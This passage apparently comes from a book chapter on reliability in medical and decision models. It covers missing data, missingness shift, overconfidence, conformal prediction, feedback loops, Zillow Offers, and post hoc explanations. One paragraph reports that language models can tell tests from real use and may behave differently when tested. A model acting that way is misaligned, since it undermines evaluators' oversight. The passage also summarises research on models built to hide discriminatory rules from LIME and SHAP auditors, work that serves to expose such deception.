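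Researchers cannot always repair a fault that they can see in a model. Chen and colleagues could redraw the heart-rate curve by hand, but not the curve for the P/F ratio, because patients whose ratio was not measured were at the same point on it as patients with a real ratio of 323. They recommend giving missing ratios their own code so that the model can treat the two groups differently.

### Using the gap as evidence

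A missing-value indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present, also separates the two groups. The original input still gets a filler value, but the model can now learn a weight for the absence. Van Ness and colleagues work out the effect for linear regression with a single input and mean imputation. Adding the indicator doesn't change the weight on the input, and the model predicts the average outcome of past patients with missing values for every new patient whose value is missing. When a dataset has many inputs, the extra indicators can cause overfitting, so Van Ness and colleagues suggest keeping only those statistically related to the outcome.

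Missing test results can be informative because doctors decide whom to test and when. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For many of the tests, the time the doctor ordered the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, and that worry may reflect things that no blood test measures.

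Gao and colleagues compared the main methods for handling missing values on 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital, predicting who would develop a bloodstream infection within seven days. Models with missing-value indicators and fixed filler values reached an AUROC of 0.782. Filling gaps with the median or the most common value reached 0.776, and predicting the missing values by regression reached 0.768. Combining indicators with more elaborate imputation added almost nothing. The differences are small, and these were regression models rather than neural networks, but the elaborate methods clearly weren't worth the extra effort here.

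Statisticians have long warned that simple fillers and indicators give biased results. Catoire and colleagues explain why the same methods can predict well, by distinguishing two probabilities that a model might estimate:

- Pr(Y | X_obs), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded values alone
- Pr(Y | X_obs, M), the probability given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether an accident victim has a brain injury, and the record does not show whether the patient takes blood thinners. One estimate of the probability of a brain injury ignores the missing entry, while a second accounts for the chance that it is missing because the patient was too badly injured to answer, which makes a brain injury more likely.

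Statistical inference usually aims to describe how the outcome depends on an input across all patients, including those for whom the input is missing. With a single input X, that relationship has two parts:

Pr(Y | X) = Pr(Y and X recorded | X) + Pr(Y and X missing | X)

Nobody can estimate the last term from the data without further assumptions, because it requires the value of X for patients whose X is unknown. Predicting from Pr(Y | X_obs, M) avoids this term. The model relies on past patients with a recorded lactate when the new patient has one, and on past patients without one when the new patient doesn't. Both groups are in the data, whatever caused the gaps. Given enough data and a suitable model, the predictions can be as good as the available information allows, even when values are missing not at random.

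The most direct way to handle missing inputs is to build one sub-model for each pattern of gaps. This needs no imputation, but it needs enough patients with each pattern, and ten inputs can produce 1,024 patterns. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, tried this on 707 patients, predicting hospital admission from ten measures of bodily stress. They found 16 patterns, with 1 to 243 patients each. The sub-models looked promising when tested on the patients used to build them, but the advantage disappeared when each patient's prediction came from models built without that patient.

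The Bordeaux data are only weak evidence that sub-models work better than multiple imputation. Catoire and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The sub-models scored 0.165 and multiple imputation scored 0.228. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, so predicting 21.7% for everyone, without using any inputs, would score about 0.170. The sub-models did barely better than that, and multiple imputation did much worse. A regression with four inputs should not normally do so badly, so something other than the missing data may have gone wrong.

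A flexible model can also use gaps as evidence when nobody intended it to. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that a sufficiently flexible model can learn to recognise filled-in values and make the best predictions based on which values were missing, under almost any fixed rule for filling gaps. The dip at 323.6 was an example. A hospital that buys a neural network trained with mean imputation can't assume that the network ignores who was tested.

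### When testing habits change

A model can reliably use missing inputs as evidence only while their absence means the same thing as it did in training. Missingness shift is a change between training and use in the pattern of missing inputs or the reasons they are missing.

In this invented example, Hospital A orders a lactate test for 10% of its patients. Of those tested, 20% have sepsis, compared with 1% of the rest. Hospital B has an identical population but tests everyone. A model trained at Hospital A learns only that tested patients have a 20% risk and untested patients a 1% risk.

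| | Hospital A, tested | Hospital A, untested | Hospital B, all tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| True rate | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 1% | 20% |

The model's predictions are perfectly calibrated at Hospital A and about seven times too high at Hospital B. Its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5 there because it gives every patient the same risk. The patients and the disease are the same at both hospitals, and only the doctors' habits differ. At a hospital that tested nobody, the model would give everyone a risk of 1%, about a third of the true rate.

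Giving the model the lactate results would help but might not solve the problem. A slightly raised result at Hospital A usually comes from a patient whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis, while at Hospital B it usually comes from a patient nobody suspected, so the same number may mean a lower risk there. Hospital A's data can't show how much lower, because the hospital never measured lactate in the other 90% of its patients.

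Ghassemi and colleagues expect the same problem with troponin, a blood test that doctors usually order when they suspect a heart attack. A model trained on those patients, without adjusting for how they were selected, would probably predict too many heart attacks at a hospital that tests more routinely. Testing also varies because some patients have less access to care. A model that has learned that untested patients are low-risk may underestimate the risk for people who needed a test but could not get one.

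Habits can change within one hospital too. Gao and colleagues note that doctors at their hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the inputs to their model, after 2017. They also warn that a rule requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check could remove the information that missing entries provide. The model's alerts could also change which tests doctors order. Their comparison could not measure any of these effects, because the training and test patients came from the same hospital in the same two years.

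One response is to predict from the recorded values alone. An accurate estimate of Pr(Y | X_obs) is unaffected by missingness shift, although it ignores any information in which values are missing. Such an estimate is hard to get because the usual methods require values to be missing at random, or a somewhat weaker condition that Catoire and colleagues describe, and developers can seldom confirm either.

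Leaving the pattern of testing out of the model may not protect it in practice. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, when doctors order tests differently. They report that ignoring which tests doctors had ordered, and when, made the predictions less accurate and less transferable. Their own network did better by learning to predict both the patient's survival and the next tests. But weekdays and weekends at one hospital differ much less than Hospitals A and B do, and the mathematical argument for their design covers only very small changes.

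Another approach is random masking, which hides randomly chosen inputs during training so that the network learns to handle many different gaps. Because these gaps are random, they are unrelated to the patient's condition, and the network can't learn from them that tested patients are at high risk. The method assumes that gaps will be equally uninformative when the network is in use.

This assumption is plausible when a laboratory's equipment determines what is missing. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict lung cancer survival from 197 genetic features, hiding ("masking") up to half of them at a time. The network ignores missing inputs instead of filling them in. They tested it on 102 patients at an American centre that had measured only 22 of the features. Its C-index, which is similar to AUROC but for survival times, was 0.570, compared with 0.555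 without masking. Masking may have helped this network a little, but a standard regression with mean imputation, the simplest remedy, also scored 0.570, and neither model was much better than guessing.

### Wrong inputs

Software can detect a missing input, but a wrong value may look like a correct one. In the pulse-and-temperature network, mistakenly entering a raised temperature for a patient with a fast pulse changes the predicted risk from high to low. An automatic check can reject a temperature of 370 degrees, but not a believable temperature that belongs to another patient.

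The more entries a model needs, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, the reoffending score that by her count needs more than 130 factors. If staff enter each answer with a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

If each entry had a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with two entries, such as age and the number of past crimes, would have about a 2% chance of containing an error. Rudin writes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine bail decisions, so two people with identical histories can be treated differently. A shorter form isn't automatically safer, though, because each error may have a larger effect when the score depends on fewer answers.

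The 73% figure covers errors anywhere on the form, and not all of these would change the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, which owns COMPAS, objects to a study that counted 137 inputs, saying that the vast majority are "needs factors" that the risk score doesn't use. If only ten answers counted, about 10% of forms would contain an error that could affect the score. Either way, the problem comes from data entry and secrecy, not from a neural network. Defendants could check the answers if they knew which ones counted and what staff had entered.

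A few errors can distort the data used to train or test a model. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared automatically extracted pneumonia records with a carefully checked version. The two were broadly similar, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate. A model trained on the unchecked records could learn the wrong level of risk, and testing it on similar records would not reveal the mistake.

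### Asking for the missing fact

All these remedies are meant for a model that can use only the inputs it receives. A system that can ask questions or order tests, as MAI-DxO did in its simulated cases, may be able to get the missing fact. It could also ask someone to repeat a measurement that doesn't fit the rest of the case.

But the system's requests change who gets tested. If it learned from lactate results at Hospital A and then ordered the test for patients no doctor suspected of having sepsis, it could overestimate their risk in the same way as the model at Hospital B. Its developers would need to check its predictions on results the system had requested. Tests also take time, and some facts are unavailable when the decision is due. An unconscious patient can't say whether they take blood thinners, so the system would still need a way to handle missing information.

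## Does a model know what situation it is in?

A system has to notice that it is missing a fact before it can ask for it. The broader ability to follow what is going on is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. After an operation, a nurse might perceive that a patient's blood pressure is falling, understand that the patient is probably bleeding, and foresee that they will go into shock without treatment.

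We have to judge a model's situation awareness, like its reasoning, from its behaviour. Good perception should make the model less confident about inputs unlike its training data. Understanding should make its output reflect facts that change what the inputs mean, and foresight should make its predictions account for how people will respond to them.

AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" differently, to mean a language model's ability to tell that it is a language model and whether it is in a test or in real use. Recent language models show this ability to a marked degree. This makes tests less informative, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. But a model that recognises a test can still fail to notice that a laboratory result belongs to another patient. The rest of this section is about awareness in Endsley's sense.

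### Why confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually calculates a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, its confidence in the higher-scoring one depends only on the difference d between the scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If a network adds no constants to its sums and its nonlinearity only sets negative totals to zero, multiplying every input by five multiplies every neuron's output and the difference between the scores by five.

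| Inputs multiplied by | Score difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

The scaled-up case may be unlike anything in the training data, but the network is much more confident about it.

Ordinary networks do have constants, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that they have the same problem. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so an input that keeps being scaled up can change region only a limited number of times before it stays in one for good. From there, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, and confidence approaches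 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input, unless two answers have identical weights in that last region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

Hein and colleagues also tested this on image classifiers, including one trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until this network was 99.9% confident in its classification, which typically took a factor of about eight. The proof doesn't directly cover real images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. But when the researchers cut the scaled values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the noise images. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the ten categories and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them.

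Many medical measurements have no fixed maximum in the software, and a simple mistake can multiply them. If a laboratory reports glucose in milligrams per decilitre to a model built for millimoles per litre, every reading is 18 times too high. Codes for missing values can have the same effect. In the invented pulse-and-temperature network, entering −1 for a missing temperature gave a patient with a fast pulse a 95% risk. Some data files use −9 instead, which would give a risk above 99.99999%.

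The usual corrections for overconfidence don't solve this. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the scores by a constant, but a proportionally larger input cancels the division. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence is high. Hein and colleagues instead trained a network to give all ten answers equal probability on noise and on slightly altered noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and it remained just as accurate on its original task. But on photographs of other everyday objects and animals, which resembled the training photographs, its confidence stayed at 76%.

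This overconfidence comes from the form of the calculation rather than from opacity. Logistic regression has the same flaw, since its weighted sum also grows with the inputs. The older radial basis function network bases its scores on the distance to training examples, so its probabilities become nearly equal far away from them. For other models, a range check on each input can detect a glucose reading that is 18 times too high, but not an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, changed hospital patient populations and electricity demand without necessarily pushing any single reading out of range.

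### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and uses its past errors to estimate how reliable its predictions are. It returns a set of possible answers, which should contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If the set contains both "survives" and "dies", the model has in effect abstained, and a person has to decide.

The method has four steps:

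1. Collect n calibration cases, which have known outcomes and played no part in training.
2. Give each case an error score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a patient an 80% chance of survival, the error score is 0.2 if the patient survived and 0.8 if not.
3. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. Call this score q. With 99 cases and α = 10%, it is the 90th score.
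4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose error score would be no higher than q.

If q is 0.6, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 40%. A patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survives", while a patient with a 45% risk gets both outcomes. If q is 0.3, an outcome needs a probability of at least 70%, so the patient with a 45% risk gets an empty set. A hospital would need a policy for empty sets as well as for sets with both outcomes.

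The 90% guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. Ties can only raise this chance. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a black box. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are less informative.

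An input scaled up by a factor of five is not exchangeable with ordinary calibration cases. The network would assign 99.995% confidence to its answer, and conformal prediction would normally return only that answer. Conformal prediction therefore can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

Moving a model to another hospital also breaks exchangeability. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict death among 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 hospitals, using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. The models were logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, and the target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of patients' prediction sets should contain the true outcome. Because of possible missingness shift, the paper reports coverage separately for patients with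 and without a particular measurement, such as urine output. In whichever group was further from the target, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

Giving each group its own value of q reduced these errors to between 1.7 and 2.6 points. But these figures combine patients from all the test hospitals, so coverage that is too low at one hospital can cancel coverage that is too high at another. When You and colleagues measured the errors within each hospital, the improvement was only about half a point for logistic regression and almost nothing for the neural network. The boosted trees did slightly worse than with a single q, although the difference could be due to chance.

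A more serious problem, which would remain even if the hospitals were identical, is that the sets can meet the overall target while missing the true outcome for most patients who die. With separate values of q, the sets from the boosted trees contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, almost exactly the target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. The guarantee is an average over everyone, and fewer than 11% of patients died, so a rule that predicted survival for everybody would have about the same overall coverage. If 10% die, for example, covering 97.7% of survivors and 16.1% of deaths gives 89.5% overall.

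You et al. raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8% by calibrating for predicted risk and outcome together, but the sets then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of patients. Abstaining on that many patients may accurately reflect what can be predicted from the first day's data, but it is useful only if doctors have time to assess those patients themselves.

### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

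A model can receive correct and familiar inputs and still miss the fact that explains them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they were ahead by about 0.02.

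The project also tested a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The model's inputs covered medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that followed. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could therefore have sent home asthmatic patients, who would have been at much higher risk without hospital care.

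The rule answered the wrong question. These are two different probabilities:

- Pr(death | asthma, usual care), which the data showed to be low
- Pr(death | asthma, treatment at home), which the hospital needed to know

The data held little evidence about how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive treatment, because so few had gone without it. More records from the same hospitals would have had the same gap.

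The researchers inferred the neural network's mistake without observing it. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned that asthma lowered risk, the more accurate network must have learned it too. They knew of possible repairs, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. Removing the input might not have been enough, because wheezing was also an input and could partly have taken its place. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The project instead chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but someone could correct this by changing one weight.

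About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable additive model, similar to the explainable boosting machine, on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison didn't include a neural network. According to a later AAAS conference summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody suspected this at the time because the rule-based system had no such rule.

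This is good evidence that an opaque model can hide dangerous patterns, but it doesn't show how dangerous the network was. As with the heart-rate mistake, a tester could have found the asthma pattern by varying that input, but would have had to think of varying chest pain too. Readability helps only when the reader can recognise that a pattern is wrong. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have missed a misleading rule that sounded plausible.

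Sometimes the person using the model knows a relevant fact that the model lacks. The COMPAS score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge knows. A judge who is unaware of the omission may give the charge no weight. Rudin argues that even a judge who is aware of it has trouble deciding how far the charge should raise or lower a black box's risk estimate. Publishing the list of inputs would solve the first problem, but neither problem depends on the model being a neural network.

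### Predictions that change the outcome

A medical prediction can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients radiotherapy was helping.

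In the invented numbers below, radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours but doubles it for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Predicted survival | 60% | 40% | |
| Survivors when everyone is treated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Survivors when the model decides | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better at telling survivors from non-survivors because the policy has widened the difference between them. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working well.

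Checking calibration would at least reveal a change, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, not the predicted 40%. But the standard response is to retrain the model on recent data. It would then predict 20% survival for these patients, which would make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, doctors don't offer the machine to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

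A model can look inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose it predicts a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with treatment that prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients then develop it, and the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate, so a hospital could withdraw one that was saving lives.

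Whether a higher AUROC indicates benefit or harm therefore depends on how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced. In the radiotherapy example, everyone used to get a beneficial treatment, so a rise in AUROC means harm. If nobody used to get a treatment and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, a fall means benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting with a single yes/no input and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference.

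These papers establish that harmful loops can occur, but their main examples are hypothetical and don't show how common such loops are. Interpretable models can also create these loops. The radiotherapy model has only one input, but inspecting the model wouldn't reveal which patients benefit from treatment.

The most direct way to find out is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which wards or hospitals use the model and then compare patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An alternative is to predict the probability of an outcome under each possible treatment, which is what the pneumonia project needed. This works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they know about every factor that influenced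 both the treatment and the outcome.

### Zillow Offers

Acting on predictions can also distort a company's view of its market. In 2018 the American property company Zillow began buying homes directly from their owners, renovating them and reselling them through Zillow Offers. It used pricing algorithms to help set its offers. To make a profit, it had to predict what each home would sell for months later.

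On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated".

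Investors suing Zillow put much of the blame on its managers, according to court orders that Zillow Group (2026) filed with a petition to the US Supreme Court. They allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. They also allege that the company cut contractors' pay and that many then took on less work, which left Zillow with homes it couldn't renovate and sell. Zillow itself cited a renovation backlog when it paused purchases in October 2021, two weeks before it blamed its forecasts.

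By a rough calculation, the alleged price increases could account for most of the expected losses if they were close to the 7% maximum on most homes. The orders mention a plan to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so a 7% increase would be $28,000 per home. They put the expected losses at up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each, but don't give the average increase. At least one of Zillow's valuation models was a neural network, and how much it contributed to the losses is also unknown. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. Zillow disputes the ruling that lets the investors sue as a group, and Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that the company had asked the Supreme Court to resolve the matter.

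Even without managers' changes, buying homes based on estimates is riskier than publishing the estimates. Suppose a model overvalues half of all homes by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%. A test on all homes would show no bias, but if owners know what their homes are worth, they will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, and the company will overpay for every home it buys. It isn't clear from Zillow's figures whether this happened there, but any company that makes offers this way has to allow for it.

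### How much context language models can find

Unlike the pneumonia model, which could use only its fixed list of inputs, a language model with access to records, search and other software can look for more information. It could compare a glucose reading with the patient's earlier results and detect that the units may be wrong. It could find a note that a patient went straight to intensive care, or medical guidance that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A lender's or property company's model could check recent news about the market.

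The studies of MAI-DxO and of the Johannesburg patients suggest that this can work for diagnosis. The gap in perception and understanding of recorded facts is much smaller than it was for models in the 1990s.

But some of the most important context isn't written down. A hospital's records may show that asthmatic patients went to intensive care, but not that this was a local habit. Even when a model has access to a fact, it may not use it, so a hospital would still have to test the model on altered cases, for example by changing "intensive care" to "ordinary ward" in a copy of a patient's record.

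Foresight is harder to supply, because search can't find an outcome nobody has observed. If hospitals have always given asthmatic patients intensive treatment, no record shows how those patients would have done at home. Unlike a fixed classifier, a language model can warn about this gap and look for a trial that fills it. But once doctors start following its advice, the new records will partly reflect that advice. To learn whether the advice helps, the hospital would need to record when doctors followed it and compare their patients with patients in similar wards that don't use the model.

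## Can an explanation be added after the decision?

A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's advice will usually want a reason, and so will an applicant refused a loan. When the model is a black box, developers often use a separate program to produce a post hoc explanation of a single output. The explanation should be faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the output. It should also help the person who receives it, which a faithful explanation may not do.

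### Four ways to explain a refusal

Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, by the number of years since their last missed payment. The lender approves applicants who score 100 or more. An applicant who earns $20,000 and last missed a payment two years ago scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan. This model is simple enough to understand without an explanation, so it is easy to check what each explanation method gets right.

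LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one case:

1. Make many copies of the application with slightly altered inputs.
2. Run the copies through the model.
3. Give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity that the last step minimises:

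Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, g is the simple model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For the refused applicant, g is about 40 + 2 × (income − 20) + 20 × (years − 2), so an extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points and an extra year since a missed payment adds 20. This formula is accurate near the applicant but not further away. For someone with an income of $50,000 and five years since a missed payment, g gives 160 and the black box gives 250.

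A counterfactual explanation is a similar case that gets a different decision. For example, the lender would have approved this applicant after five years instead of two, or with an income of $50,000. To tell which of these cases is closer to the applicant's, someone has to decide how many dollars count as much as a year.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The contribution of input j is

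Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the others have stand-in values. With two inputs, the formula averages the effect of switching an input to the applicant's value first and the effect of switching it last.

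The stand-in values are necessary because the model can't run with an input missing. One reasonable choice is to use the values of the average applicant, who in this example earns $40,000 and last missed a payment five years ago. Another is to use those of the average approved applicant, who earns $80,000 and last missed a payment six years ago.

| Inputs with the refused applicant's values | Score, average applicant as stand-in | Score, average approved applicant as stand-in |
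|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 480 |
| Income only | 100 | 120 |
| Years only | 80 | 160 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| **Contribution of income** | **−70** | **−240** |
| **Contribution of years** | **−90** | **−200** |

In the first column, for example, income contributes ½(100 − 200) + ½(40 − 80) = −70. The missed payment is the main reason for the refusal in that column, but income is the main reason in the other, even though only the stand-in differs between them. SHAP software usually averages over many stand-ins, but someone still has to choose which group of stand-ins to use.

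Saliency maps are the heatmaps that researchers used to look for shortcuts in X-rays. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the score for a label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another kind, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by how far that pixel differs from the baseline. The baseline is often a black image, in which case any black pixel in the real image gets zero. This is a problem when the evidence is dark, as the air around a collapsed lung can be.

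### Does an explanation have to match the model?

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation always matched the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation in any case.

Rudin also warns that an explanation could match all of a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call approximations like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions". The dispute is hard to settle because COMPAS's workings are secret.

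Her first argument applies to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual describes only what would have changed one decision. The claim that the lender would have approved the applicant after five years is exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it with one run. An explanation can therefore be completely accurate even if it leaves most of the model undescribed.

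The 90% argument is harder to answer. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* compares post hoc explanations to the ideal gas law, which ignores the attraction between molecules and so works only when that attraction is unimportant. But physicists know roughly when to stop using the gas law, while a loan applicant has no way to know when to stop trusting an explanation from LIME. An imperfect approximation can still be useful, but its users need to know where it holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving people that information with each explanation, including how stable the explanation is.

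### Scrambled networks and hidden rules

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until none of the learned weights remained. Saliency maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same throughout. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed.

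With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative pixels soon lost any relation to the original map, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a network. A map that highlights the right object may therefore show only where the object is.

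Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network, but a user may still be unable to learn from the map why the network chose a label. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute".

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can also fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart and built models that used a discriminatory rule on real cases and a harmless rule on altered ones. The table shows how often the explanation ranked a harmless input, instead of race or gender, as the most important.

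| Dataset | Real rule | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions that still followed the real rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race only | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race only | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender only | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked nearly perfectly, and the models built to fool it followed the discriminatory rule in every real case. The models built to fool SHAP applied the harmless rule to some real cases because the detector mistook those cases for altered ones.

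An auditor could have caught the model built on the COMPAS data without an explanation, simply by counting its decisions by race, because it gave one prediction to every Black defendant and the other to everyone else. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant often do. An honest lender's explanations can also mislead, since a network can behave strangely on unrealistic inputs without anyone having planned it.

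### Why explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one said they often found different methods giving conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

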